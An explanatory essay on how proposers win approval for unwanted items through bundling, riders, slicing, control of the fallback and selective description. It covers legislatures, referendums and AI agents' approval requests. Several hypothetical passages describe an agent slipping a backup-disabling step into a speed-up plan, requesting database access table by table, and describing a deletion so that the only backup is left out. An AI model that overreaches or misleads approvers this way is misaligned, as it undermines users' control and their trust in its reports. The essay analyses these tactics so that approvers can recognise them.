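# Bundling, Riders and Selective Description in Proposals Presented for Approval

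## What a proposer controls when someone else must approve

Many institutions split a decision between a party that writes a proposal and a party that can only accept or refuse it. A legislature sends a bill to a president, and a school board sends a budget to the voters. The right to refuse gives limited protection, because the proposer decides what goes into the proposal and usually how to describe it. The proposer can use both powers to win consent for things the other party would refuse if asked about each one separately. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in legislatures and referendums. It now also arises in software, where AI systems ask people for approval before acting.

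A hypothetical legislature sends its president an 800-page bill. Nearly all of it pays for hospitals and roads, which she wants. A clause on page 612 exempts one mining company from a pollution limit. She would veto that clause on its own, but she can only sign or veto the whole bill.

A shop owner asks an AI agent to speed up a slow website. The agent replies with a six-step plan and asks the owner to approve or reject it. Five steps shrink images and tidy the code, and the other switches off the nightly backup, which does slow the server down. The owner wants a faster site but would also like to keep the backup.

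The legislature and the agent are *proposers*, the people, bodies or AI agents that decide what comes up for approval and usually how to describe it. The president and the shop owner are *approvers*, the people or bodies who can accept or refuse. The *fallback*, also called the status quo or the reversion point, is whatever happens after a refusal. In these cases, the old law stays in force and the website stays slow. Both cases involve a *take-it-or-leave-it proposal*, which the approver can accept or refuse as a whole but not amend. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, find the same arrangement in treaties that a legislature may ratify but not rewrite, in ballot initiatives, and in plans that a subordinate puts to a superior.

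*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses *AI agent* to mean a system that combines a large language model with other software to call and run external tools. A *tool call* is the exact instruction, with its arguments, that the agent sends to software to act. An *approval request* is the agent's message asking a person to allow an action or a series of actions. The software runs the tool call, not the request that the shop owner reads.

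### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much a proposer gains from having the sole right to make a proposal. Their result is easiest to see in Cameron and McCarty's simplified version, which has a single approver and treats the possible policies as points on a line.

Each point on the line stands for a possible outcome, say a level of spending. The approver's ideal point is v, and the fallback q lies somewhere below it. The approver cares only about how far the outcome falls from v, and so accepts a proposal b whenever b is at least as close to v as the fallback is:

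|b − v| ≤ |q − v|

The proposals that pass this test run from q up to 2v − q, which is the mirror image of q on the far side of v. A proposer who wants a high figure therefore asks for 2v − q, or for its own ideal if that is lower. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. Otherwise the proposer would have to shave off a sliver.)

Suppose the fallback is at 0, the approver's ideal at 0.4 and the proposer's ideal at 1. The approver accepts anything up to 0.8, so the proposer asks for 0.8 and gets it. That outcome is 0.4 from the approver's ideal, the same distance as the fallback. If the fallback moves to −0.2, the limit rises to 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1. The proposer then gets its ideal because refusal has become worse for the approver, even though neither side's preferences have changed.

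| Fallback | Highest proposal the approver accepts | Outcome | Approver's distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 (no change) | 0.2 |

In the last row, the fallback is already above the approver's ideal, so the approver would agree only to a cut, which the proposer has no reason to offer.

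Romer and Rosenthal had local public spending in mind. Their proposer, the "agenda setter", is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that half the voters will accept. In one of their examples, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved, although on an ordinary cost-benefit calculation the right size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, every voter would prefer a cheaper replacement to the one they approve.

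The proposer would lose this power if anyone could put a rival figure on the ballot. The winner would then be the figure the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, likes best. That voter could hold out for 0.4, which isn't possible with only one proposer because no one else can offer it.

### Why the right to refuse protects so little

Without a veto, the proposer would take 1. With a fallback of 0, the veto brings the outcome down to 0.8. It can't bring the outcome closer to 0.4, because refusing the proposal only yields the fallback, and the proposer chose 0.8 with that in mind.

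The number of refusals is also weak evidence of how much an approver gains. A proposer who knows exactly what the approver will accept never makes an offer that fails, and Cameron and McCarty warn that an unused veto may still be shifting policy. An approver who never refuses might be getting a good deal or gaining nothing.

Refusals occur when the proposer does not know what the approver will accept. Suppose the fallback is 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, and the approver's ideal is either 0.25 or 0.6. A strict approver, with an ideal of 0.25, accepts nothing above 0.5, while a lenient one would accept 1. The proposer does best to offer 1 and risk refusal if the chance of facing the strict type is no more than half, and to offer 0.5 otherwise. A lenient approver therefore benefits from being taken for a strict one, because the outcome is then 0.1 from their ideal instead of 0.4. If a second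 offer may follow, this gives some approvers a reason to refuse a proposal they prefer to the fallback.

Cameron and McCarty report a proof by the political scientist David Primo that, if both sides know each other's wishes, the proposer makes the same offer however many rounds of bargaining remain. In Primo's set-up, the first accepted proposal ends the bargaining. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a legislature in which the proposer can make further proposals after one passes, tailoring each to the fallback left by the last vote. She ends up with her favourite outcome, whatever the initial fallback. This result requires several voters and a policy with enough dimensions that some majority can always gain from a further step in her direction. If there is only one approver and the policy varies along a single line, an approver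 who has accepted 0.8 will not accept anything higher.

### The Oregon school budgets

Oregon's school finance law provided a test of the model. A school district could raise a certain amount without a referendum but needed one to raise more. The law tied that amount to the district's 1916 spending, plus 6% a year, so it varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with the schools of the 1970s. In many districts it was zero. If school budgets followed the median voter's wishes, this amount should not have affected current spending. If superintendents had agenda power, districts that could raise less without a referendum should have spent more.

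Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 districts that voted on their budgets in 1971. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Superintendents proposed budgets about 14% higher when the fallback, the budget that applied if voters rejected the proposal, was just below that amount than when it was just above. Some Oregon districts did shut their schools for several months after failed votes.

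Sixty-nine of the districts passed the first proposal, and the other 42 needed between two and four attempts. Superintendents resubmitted 16 of the 42 defeated proposals unchanged, raised three slightly, and cut only ten by more than 2%, although Romer and Rosenthal's theory implied that they would ask for less each time.

The voters also seem to have known almost nothing about state aid, which averaged $229 per pupil, and they voted as if it did not exist. Ladha and colleagues estimate that this raised proposed spending by roughly 30%. In a substantial number of districts it added a further 14%, because voters who overlooked the aid wrongly believed that a refusal would close the schools. Approvers decide based on what they think will happen if they refuse. The study shows that superintendents benefited from the voters' ignorance, but not that they hid the aid.

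Comparisons between districts can mislead, since places with low fallbacks may differ in other ways. A change in the law gives firmer evidence. From 1987 to 1990 Oregon gave districts a "safety net" that guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending if a vote failed. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the new fallback sharply limited superintendents' ability to win large budgets by threat. Agenda power also varies by district. In a study of 544 New York districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

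### When the approver may amend

In the US House of Representatives, the Rules Committee proposes the terms on which members consider a bill. Strand and Lang define an *open rule* as one that permits every amendment that relates directly to the bill. A *closed rule* excludes amendments. Many rules fall between these two.

The agenda-setter model describes a closed rule. Under an open rule, the approver can amend a proposal of 0.8 to 0.4 and pass it, whatever the fallback is. The proposer's only remaining power is to propose nothing. If the fallback is 0, it still makes a proposal, because it prefers 0.4 to 0. If the fallback is 0.6, it proposes nothing, because any proposal would be amended to 0.4, which is worse for it.

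An approver who knows less than the proposer can be worse off with the right to amend. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argued that a legislative committee has less reason to study a subject, and to share what it learns, if everyone else can then rewrite its bill. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, found that this depends on who sits on the committee. When its members have differing interests, an open rule, which allows amendments, can bring out all they know, while a closed rule, which bars them, always wastes some of it. When their interests are alike, the closed rule brings out more, and the gain outweighs what the legislature loses by accepting a bill that favours the committee's preferences.

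Software for AI agents uses both rules. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 pause to ask the user before at least some actions. The simplest prompts offer only "allow" and "deny", which is a closed rule. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, which on its own is also a closed rule. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the developer decide for each tool whether the reviewer may approve, edit, reject or answer a call. In one example from its documentation, the reviewer can edit what the agent writes to a file but can only approve or reject a database command. If an agent makes several such calls at once, they need *itemized approval*, meaning a separate decision on each item or action.

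Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, comes close to an open rule for plans. The user can approve a plan, send it back with a note on what to change, or open it in a text editor and rewrite it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to allow a single action. Part of that gap may be due to amendments, since a rejected plan normally goes back for revision. The decision on the plan also matters more than it used to, because one approval option has a second AI model review the later steps, and the plan may then be the only thing the user judges.

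### Contents, fallback and description

A proposer can shape the contents of the proposal, its description and the fallback, which is what happens if the proposal is refused. Romer and Rosenthal treated the fallback as fixed by law, but they saw that an agency would have reason to want a low one. They warned that "zero-base" budgeting, in which a programme starts each review with no money guaranteed, could backfire for this reason. No majority wants to leave an essential service with nothing, so the agency that runs it can ask for more. Items attached to must-pass bills also benefit from the fear of what refusal would bring. An agent could worsen the fallback by removing the old version of a program before asking to install the new one, because a refusal would then leave the user with neither.

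A *bundle* puts several separable items to a single yes-or-no decision, as the six-step website plan does. An *omnibus bill* joins many measures for one vote, and they often cover different subjects, such as farm subsidies, airport fees and prison staffing. A *rider* is an item attached to a proposal on another matter because it would probably fail alone, like the mining exemption in the hospital bill.

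In a *logroll*, each item lacks enough support alone, but together they give enough approvers something they want. Suppose three legislators decide by majority. A bridge would leave Ana 5 better off and Ben and Cleo each 2 worse off. A harbour would leave Ben 5 better off and Ana and Cleo each 2 worse off. Either project alone would lose two to one. Together they leave Ana and Ben each 3 better off and Cleo 4 worse off, so the package passes. A logroll needs several approvers who want different things, whereas a rider can work on a single approver. An agent's lone user can therefore face a rider but not a logroll.

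Proposers can also use *slicing*, which breaks one item into parts so that each can win approval separately or in a different bundle. If a user would refuse an agent access to a whole customer database, the agent might ask for one table at a time. Either bundling or slicing can win approval for *overreach*, an action by an agent that goes beyond what the user asked for.

A description can mislead without being false. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder that holds 2 gigabytes of temporary files and the only backup of a customer list. If the agent says "This deletes 2 gigabytes of temporary files", the statement is true but omits the backup, whereas "This deletes only temporary files" would be false. The true statement is an example of *selective disclosure*, which means saying only true things while leaving out facts that would change the approver's decision. *Framing* means choosing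 among descriptions of the same facts to influence the decision. For example, a user may well react differently to "the clean-up keeps 95% of your files" than to "the clean-up deletes 5% of your files", although both describe the same result.

Lies, omissions and framing call for different defences. An approver can catch a lie if they have a *verifiable disclosure*, a description they can check against evidence the proposer did not write. One example of such evidence is the *action log*, a record of tool calls that the surrounding software writes, not the agent, though it shows an action only after the fact. The same evidence can reveal the missing backup if someone looks. It doesn't help against framing, because both versions of the sentence match the record.

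## How bundling gets unwanted items accepted

A bundle can win approval for unwanted items even if the approver reads every line and nobody misleads her. Take the president and the hospital bill again, and suppose she can put a number on each item, measured against the old law. Hospital funding is worth 10 to her. The mining exemption costs her 4, a sugar subsidy costs her 3, and a waiver of some safety inspections costs her 2. Her values are *separable*, which means that what one item is worth to her does not depend on which others pass, so she can simply add them up. She accepts any bundle whose values sum to at least zero:

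10 − 4 − 3 − 2 = 1

She signs. Had the legislature sent her the four items separately, she would have vetoed three of them.

### Spending the approver's surplus

Hospital funding alone would leave the president 10 better off than under the old law. The proposer can use up that surplus by adding riders that make her worse off. Suppose a fourth possible rider, a tax break for a shipping company, would leave her 6 worse off. All four riders together would leave her 15 worse off, which is more than the surplus, so the proposer has to choose among them.

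| Rider | Cost to the president | Gain to the proposer | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining exemption | 4 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Inspection waiver | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Sugar subsidy | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Shipping tax break | 6 | 13 | 2.2 |

The natural method is to add riders in order of how much the proposer gains per unit of the president's surplus they use. This selects the mining exemption, the waiver and the subsidy, which together use 9 units and bring the proposer 24. The one remaining unit is too little for the tax break. The proposer can do slightly better with just the mining exemption and the tax break, which together use exactly 10 units and bring in 25. This is an example of the knapsack problem, in which adding items in ranked order is only guaranteed to give the best answer when the items can be divided. If the proposer can shrink the tax break to a sixth of its size, it fits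 alongside the other three riders, and the total rises to about 26.

A rider can get into the bill even if the president dislikes it. The proposer adds the mining exemption first because it is so lucrative for the proposer, even though the president dislikes it more than the waiver or the subsidy. When the proposer uses up the whole surplus, the president is exactly as well off as if she had vetoed the bill, like the approver in the agenda-setter model.

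The size of the surplus depends on what happens if the bill fails. If the hospitals would close without it, the funding might be worth 20 to her, and she would accept all four riders to get it. If another bill already offers the same funding, there is no surplus to offset the riders.

### When a majority decides

A bundle that goes to a vote only has to leave a majority, rather than everyone, at least as well off as the fallback. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) gives an example with five voters and three items, in which each voter gains or loses 1 from each item.

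| Voter | Item A | Item B | Item C | Whole bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Votes in favour | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The bundle passes 3 to 2, although items B and C would each lose 3 to 2 if voted on separately. Whether that is a bad result depends on how it is judged. The group as a whole comes out slightly ahead, with total gains of 8 and losses of 7, but the majority gets its way on only one of the three items.

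Voters 2 and 3 gain very little from the bundle, but their votes count as much as voter 1's. A proposer therefore wants supporters to be only just satisfied and the losses to fall on people who would vote no anyway. Jones and colleagues compare this to gerrymandering, in which mapmakers waste the other side's votes by packing some of its voters into a few districts and spreading the rest thinly.

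Bundling can also defeat popular items. In another of the paper's examples, seven voters each like only four of nine items, so they all vote against the bundle, even though seven of the items have a 4–3 majority. A vote on a large bundle is therefore weak evidence of how much support each item has. If only 3 of 21 voters support a bundle of 15 items, every item could still have majority support. If all 21 support it, the paper's formula guarantees a majority for just two of the items.

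### Random bundles and hostile ones

These examples are contrived. To see how bundles perform when nobody is manipulating them, Jones and colleagues also simulated 10,000 bundles, each with 101 voters and 101 items. In one version, every voter's view of every item was decided by a coin flip. In another, voters and items had positions in a two-dimensional space, so like-minded voters tended to agree across items.

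On average, the decision on the bundle left the group slightly better off than the opposite decision would have. With coin-flip preferences, *n* voters and *m* items, the expected score is

2 / (π√(nm))

on a scale where 1 means that everybody gets their way on everything. For 101 voters and 101 items this comes to about 0.006. Separate votes would score about 0.08 by the same kind of calculation, so the bundle captures less than a tenth of the available value. The loss disappears as voters come to agree. If each voter favours each item with probability 0.6 and the group is large, nearly every item would pass alone, and so does the bundle.

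Results are much worse when a hostile proposer sorts the items. In the paper, this proposer wants the minority's choice on every item, knows every voter's preferences, and can divide all the items into any number of bundles. One constructed case has 13 voters and 21 items, of which 11 have majority support. The majority loses on all 21 items because the proposer puts the 11 popular ones into one bundle, which fails with two votes, and the ten unpopular ones into another, which passes with ten.

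Less contrived groups were nearly as vulnerable. When preferences were set by coin flip, the hostile proposer could almost always sort the items so that the majority lost on more than two-thirds of them. In the most extreme case, the majority lost on 12 of 13.

Jones and colleagues then repeated the exercise with real opinions on 11 policy questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. The questions covered subjects such as immigration, a ban on assault-style weapons and higher taxes on millionaires. The researchers drew 1,000 imaginary committees from the respondents, each with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and 11 others. In all 1,000, a hostile proposer could defeat the majority on most of the questions, usually seven or eight of the 11. In the worst case, the majority got its way only on free trade agreements.

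The choice of data probably exaggerates the danger. The survey had 15 suitable questions, but the researchers dropped the four on which people agreed most. They excluded anyone who was neutral on any of the remaining 11, which removed about nine in ten respondents. A real proposer would also have to guess at preferences that the paper's hostile proposer knows, although a committee chair who has worked with the same members for years may guess well.

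The results also depend on two assumptions about what voters want. The first is that their values are separable, meaning that a voter's view of one item doesn't depend on whether the others pass. But legislators may want more teachers only if a tax increase pays for them, and separate votes could then approve the teachers and reject the tax. The second is that every item matters equally to every voter, so a voter accepts a bundle only if she likes more than half of its items. This excludes packages that benefit all the approvers because each accepts a small loss for a larger gain. It also excludes the hospital bill, in which one item outweighs three that the president dislikes. Dropping the second assumption could therefore make bundles look better or worse.

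Jones and colleagues go further and say their result implies that a high proportion of existing law would lack majority support if legislators voted on it piece by piece. The mathematics shows only that this is possible. Finding out whether it is true would require knowing what legislators think of each piece.

### Packages in which every item is unpopular

In the table of five voters, item A was popular and helped to carry the other two. A package can pass without any popular item at all:

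| Voter | Item A | Item B | Item C | Whole bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Votes in favour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each item would lose 3 to 2 if voted on separately, but the bundle wins 3 to 2. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) presents the same case with the votes reversed, so each item would pass alone but the bundle would fail.

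Two paradoxes from 1976 describe this effect. In *Ostrogorski's paradox*, a party wins an election although most voters disagree with it on most issues, or on every issue in the strict version. If one party promises all three items and its rival promises none, voters 1, 2 and 3 elect the party that holds the minority position on each item. As Kelly recounts, the political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named the paradox after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had warned that "all manner of mischief" follows when a single contest mixes several issues.

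In 1976, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described what is now called *Anscombe's paradox* in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will*. When items are voted on separately, most voters can be on the losing side most of the time, even though the majority prevails in every vote. If the five voters decide item by item, they reject all three items, and voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose two of the three votes. This complicates the objection that the bundle defeats the majority, because here separate votes also leave a majority of people dissatisfied.

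Gehrlein and Merlin, in *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, calculated that the strict version of the paradox has a probability of less than 2% with three issues and a large electorate. With four issues, the probability is close to zero, even under an assumption that overstates it. They conclude that nobody is likely ever to see a case in a real vote of any size. Jones and colleagues agree that such outcomes may rarely arise by accident. Their hostile proposer, however, can search through every way of sorting the items, works with small committees, and is content to defeat the majority on most items instead of all of them. The low probability is therefore much less reassuring for a bill whose author chose its contents than for a party platform that nobody designed to exploit the paradox.

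There is also a limit that searching cannot overcome. If all items matter equally, a package passes only when more than half the voters like more than half the items. It therefore fails if three-quarters or more of all opinions, counting one per voter per item, are unfavourable. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, credit this "Rule of 3/4" to Carl Wagner. They also cite a result that rules out Anscombe's paradox if every pair of voters disagrees on fewer than about 41% of the issues. A proposer with nothing popular to offer therefore needs contested items and divided voters. Baharav and colleagues extended Wagner's rule to issues of unequal weight, where the limit is easier to escape. One item that voters care about enough, like the hospital funding, can supply enough favourable opinion by itself.

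### Slicing items before bundling them

Breaking a bundle into smaller ones doesn't necessarily protect voters. Jones and colleagues imagine seven people ordering a pizza: three vegetarians, three who want only meat, and one who eats anything. They vote on a pizza with everything, and it loses 6 to 1. The owner then offers the meat toppings and the vegetables in separate votes. Each passes 4 to 3, so the group orders the same pizza that six of the seven had just rejected.

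Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, showed how much a proposer can gain by cutting policies into parts and combining parts of different policies in one bill. In their model, a part's value to each voter is proportional to its size, so half of a space programme is worth half as much as the whole. Their main example has three voters, majority rule and three policies, which the proposer wants to pass in full.

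| Voter | Education | Gun control | Taxes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | +3 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | +3 | −1 |

Each of the three policies loses 2 to 1 when voted on separately, and a bill containing all three loses 3 to 0. If the proposer bundles only education and gun control, voters 1 and 2 each gain 1 and the bill passes, but the tax policy still fails on its own. Ordinary bundling therefore gets the proposer two of the three policies.

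Now the proposer cuts every policy in half and pairs the halves:

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of education, half of gun control | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | Passes 2–1 |
| Half of education, half of taxes | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 | Passes 2–1 |
| Half of gun control, half of taxes | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Passes 2–1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

All three policies pass in full. Each voter supported two of the three bills, and each ends up one unit worse off than if the legislature had passed nothing.

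The voters in this model look ahead, and they know the whole agenda and one another's preferences. When the last bill comes up, voters 2 and 3 each gain half a unit by passing it, whatever happened earlier, so it passes. The same reasoning applies to the bill before it, and to the one before that. All three voters would be better off if they agreed to reject everything, but on every bill two voters gain by breaking the agreement.

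Câmara and Eguia prove that this result holds generally. Except when the whole platform could pass as one bill or nothing could pass, the bills that pass under majority rule always leave a majority no better off than the fallback. If a majority were still strictly better off, the proposer could add more of what the voters dislike and still get the bills passed.

The proof draws on a model of persuasion by Alonso and Câmara, which has the same mathematics. In that model, someone who wants a proposal to pass chooses what test to run before the vote. Each result mixes circumstances in which the proposal is good for a voter with others in which it is bad, much as a bill mixes policies the voter likes with policies she doesn't.

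### Why a cap of one bill can help

An obvious response to slicing is to limit the number of bills. Câmara and Eguia find that if all voters rank the policies in the same order, and agree on which ones are better than nothing, then no voter loses from a limit of one bill and some may gain. They offer this result as theoretical support for omnibus bills.

A second example that meets these conditions has two voters, either of whom can pass a bill alone. Both value education at +2. Gun control is worth −1 to voter 1 and −3 to voter 2, and taxes are worth −6 and −5. Without a cap, the proposer's best plan uses two bills. The first combines half of education with all of gun control, and voter 1 barely accepts it. The second combines the other half of education with a fifth of the taxes, and voter 2 barely accepts it. Voter 1 ends up at −0.2 and voter 2 at −2.

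With a cap of one bill, the proposer does best by seeking voter 1's support with all of education, all of gun control and a sixth of the taxes. Voter 1 then breaks even and voter 2 ends up at about −1.8. Both do slightly better than before, but voter 2, who opposed the bill, still loses heavily.

Capping the number of bills works because the voters all rank the policies in the same order. The proposer starts with the policies voters like most and moves down the list for as long as someone will still vote yes. With more bills, the proposer can target different voters in turn and so pass policies further down the list, including ones that everyone dislikes.

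In the example with three voters, the voters rank the policies differently, and the guarantee no longer holds. The proposer's best single bill contains all of education, all of gun control and half of the taxes. Under that bill, voters 1 and 2 break even instead of losing 1, but voter 3 loses 2.5. A cap would therefore help voters 1 and 2 but hurt voter 3.

Under the same conditions as the cap, all voters would do at least as well under a unanimity rule as under any other voting rule. Each voter could block any bill that would leave her worse off than the fallback.

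A lone approver already has this protection, because if she accepts only bundles worth at least zero to her, their total value is also at least zero, however finely the proposer divides the items. The protection fails if her values are not separable, meaning that the value of one item depends on which others she accepts. When an agent asks for a customer database one table at a time, the user might see little harm in sharing any single table but much more in sharing all of them, because someone who holds every table can match names to addresses and purchases.

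### Proposals made one after another

In Câmara and Eguia's model, a policy is final once it passes. A proposer who can amend passed policies may have even more power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper on repeated proposals, explains how this works and when it fails.

The paper's example has four policies. The rankings below are one set of preferences that fits it. The fallback is Z, which the proposer likes least.

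| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

In each of three rounds, the proposer offers a replacement for the policy then in force, and the policy in force after the last round takes effect. She proposes Y, then X, then W. All three pass, so she gets her favourite, W, although every voter would rather have kept the original policy, Z.

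Voters 1 and 3 foresee this and vote for Y anyway. If they refuse it, the proposer still has two rounds in which she can reach X, which both voters like less than W. Refusing Y would not preserve Z, because the voters can't commit to refusing later proposals.

Ali and colleagues call a problem *manipulable* if, for every policy other than the proposer's favourite, both she and a majority prefer some alternative. Given enough rounds, she is guaranteed her favourite outcome if and only if the problem is manipulable.

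Whether a proposer can manipulate a vote depends partly on how many issues it covers. If the voters differ only over one number, such as total spending, the median voter can stop the proposer from moving it further. With three or more independent issues, the proposer can almost always manipulate the vote. A proposer who can't make progress on one issue can therefore gain by adding others, even a settled issue on which the law already suits her.

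The proposer can get her way even more easily if she can bundle the decision with payments or local projects. She can then take something from one voter and share it among all the others, who vote yes. By repeating this with different voters, she gets her favourite outcome within three rounds under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority.

If one voter has a veto, the proposer cannot take from that voter to pay the rest, so the result about money does not extend to a lone approver such as the president. Her power also depends on being the only person who can make proposals and on there being a known last round. If the rounds could go on forever, voters in the example would refuse to move from Y to X, because they would expect X to lead to W, and a majority prefers Y to W. The proposer would then get no further than Y. A firm deadline is therefore a large part of her power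 in this model, although it might look like a safeguard against endless amendments.

### When the proposer does not know what will pass

In the earlier models in this section, the proposer knows fully what the approvers want. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who is uncertain what a single approver wants, with a policy that varies along one dimension. They find that this proposer often does best to offer a menu of policies and let the approver choose.

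The strict and lenient approvers, with ideals of 0.25 and 0.6 and a fallback of 0, show why. If the proposer thinks the two equally likely, a single offer of 1 and a single offer of 0.5 both give an average outcome of 0.5. If the proposer instead offers a menu of 0.5 and 0.7, the strict approver takes 0.5. The lenient one is equally far from both options and takes 0.7 if she breaks the tie in the proposer's favour. The average then rises to 0.6, and neither approver is worse off than with the single offer of 0.5.

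How wide a menu the proposer should offer depends on where the proposer thinks the approver's ideal lies. If it is more likely to lie near the fallback than near the proposer's ideal, the proposer should offer every option between those two points, and an approver whose ideal lies in that range gets exactly what she wants. If the approver probably agrees with the proposer, and the proposer doesn't mind risk much, the best choice can be a single offer of 1. An approver with a reputation for agreeing with the proposer therefore gets less choice. For many beliefs between these cases, such as a bell curve over the approver's possible ideals, the best menu runs from some minimum up to 1. A proposer who is more worried about refusal sets the minimum lower.

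Kartik and colleagues cite a 2007 bill that funded the US war in Iraq. Congress first passed a version that set an April 2008 deadline for withdrawing troops, and President George W. Bush vetoed it. He later signed a version that replaced the deadline with vague metrics, which left him more discretion. The example fits the model only loosely, because Congress gave way after a veto, whereas the model assumes that the proposer makes only one offer.

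A menu works in this model because different approvers choose different options from it. It would not help get the riders in the hospital bill accepted. If the legislature offered the president a version with many riders and a version with few, she would choose the one with few, however much she valued the hospitals.

Uncertainty still limits the proposer in that case, because adding riders risks a veto. Suppose the hospital funding might be worth 10 to the president or only 5. Riders that do her 5 or less in harm can bring the proposer 12 for certain. Riders that do her 10 in harm bring 25, but only if she values the funding at 10. A proposer who cares only about the average gain should choose the more harmful riders if the chance that she values it at 10 is above 48%, and the less harmful ones otherwise.

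## Attaching riders to bills that must pass

The hospital bill could carry riders because it gave the president something she wanted. A bill can also carry riders because she fears what will happen without it. For example, a bill that continues last year's spending gives her nothing new, but she may accept riders on it if refusing it would close government offices and leave staff unpaid.

A *must-pass bill* is one whose failure would do so much harm that few legislators will vote against it. In the US Congress, the main examples are the annual appropriations bills, which fund government agencies, and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a yearly law on military policy. If Congress misses the deadline for appropriations and does not pass a stopgap, called a *continuing resolution*, parts of the government shut down.

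A refusal seldom means a permanent shutdown. More often it means a delay while someone takes the rider out and the two chambers vote again. Suppose the approver is sure that a refusal would get the rider removed. She will still accept the bill if

(1 − *s*) × *h* ≤ *c* × *d*

where *h* is the harm the rider would do, *s* is the chance of repealing it before it does any, *c* is the cost of each extra day of shutdown, and *d* is the number of days it would take to remove the rider. If a day costs her 3 and removal takes four days, she accepts any rider that does up to 12 in harm. If she also thinks there is an even chance of repealing it later, she accepts up to 24. A proposer therefore gains by adding a rider late, when removing it takes longest, and can even gain from the approver's hope of undoing it.

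### The clause on senators' phone records

In October 2025, during a government shutdown that lasted 43 days, senators learned that the FBI had analysed some of their phone records in 2023 while investigating Donald Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election. John Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader, responded by adding a clause to the funding bill that would end the shutdown. Freking and Jalonick (2025), in *House votes to repeal new law that allows senators to sue government*, report that he added it in the final hours before the Senate passed the bill. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had agreed to the wording, and the White House knew about it.

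The clause let only senators sue the government for $500,000 each time investigators obtained their data without telling them. It applied back to 2022, as NOTUS reported, so it covered the records from 2023.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said he did not know about the clause until the Senate had passed the bill, according to Axios' *House votes to repeal Senate's $500k perk for seized phone records* (2025). Some Republican senators had also missed it. Rick Scott of Florida, who could have sued under it, said he had no idea how it got in.

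The bill reached the House floor on 12 November, in a debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Providing for Consideration of Senate Amendment to H.R. 5371* (2025). The Rules Committee had met until about 1:30 that morning, and its Republican members had voted down an amendment to delete the clause. The committee allowed one hour of debate and a single motion, to accept the Senate's text. "The vote today is straight up or straight down," Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, told the House. The committee also ruled out points of order, which are objections that a bill breaks the chamber's own rules.

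Republicans argued that any change would send the bill back to the Senate and prolong the shutdown. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, replied that the Senate had finished the whole package in less than two days and could delete one clause very quickly. He said the people who wrote the clause were counting on this fear of delay. He also doubted that a later repeal would become law. But Johnson had promised a separate vote on repeal after some of his members threatened to defeat the funding bill, and Scott had already introduced a repeal bill. Nearly all House Republicans voted for the funding bill.

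By then House members knew about the clause, and many had denounced it. But they had found it too late to remove it without delay, and their own leaders had refused them a vote on it. If they had learned of it before the Senate voted, deleting it might have taken hours instead of days. Scott told the House a week later that the clause had not gone through committee in either chamber and could never have passed if Congress had discussed it openly (*Repeal of Senate Notification Requirements Relating to Legal Process*, Congressional Record, 2025).

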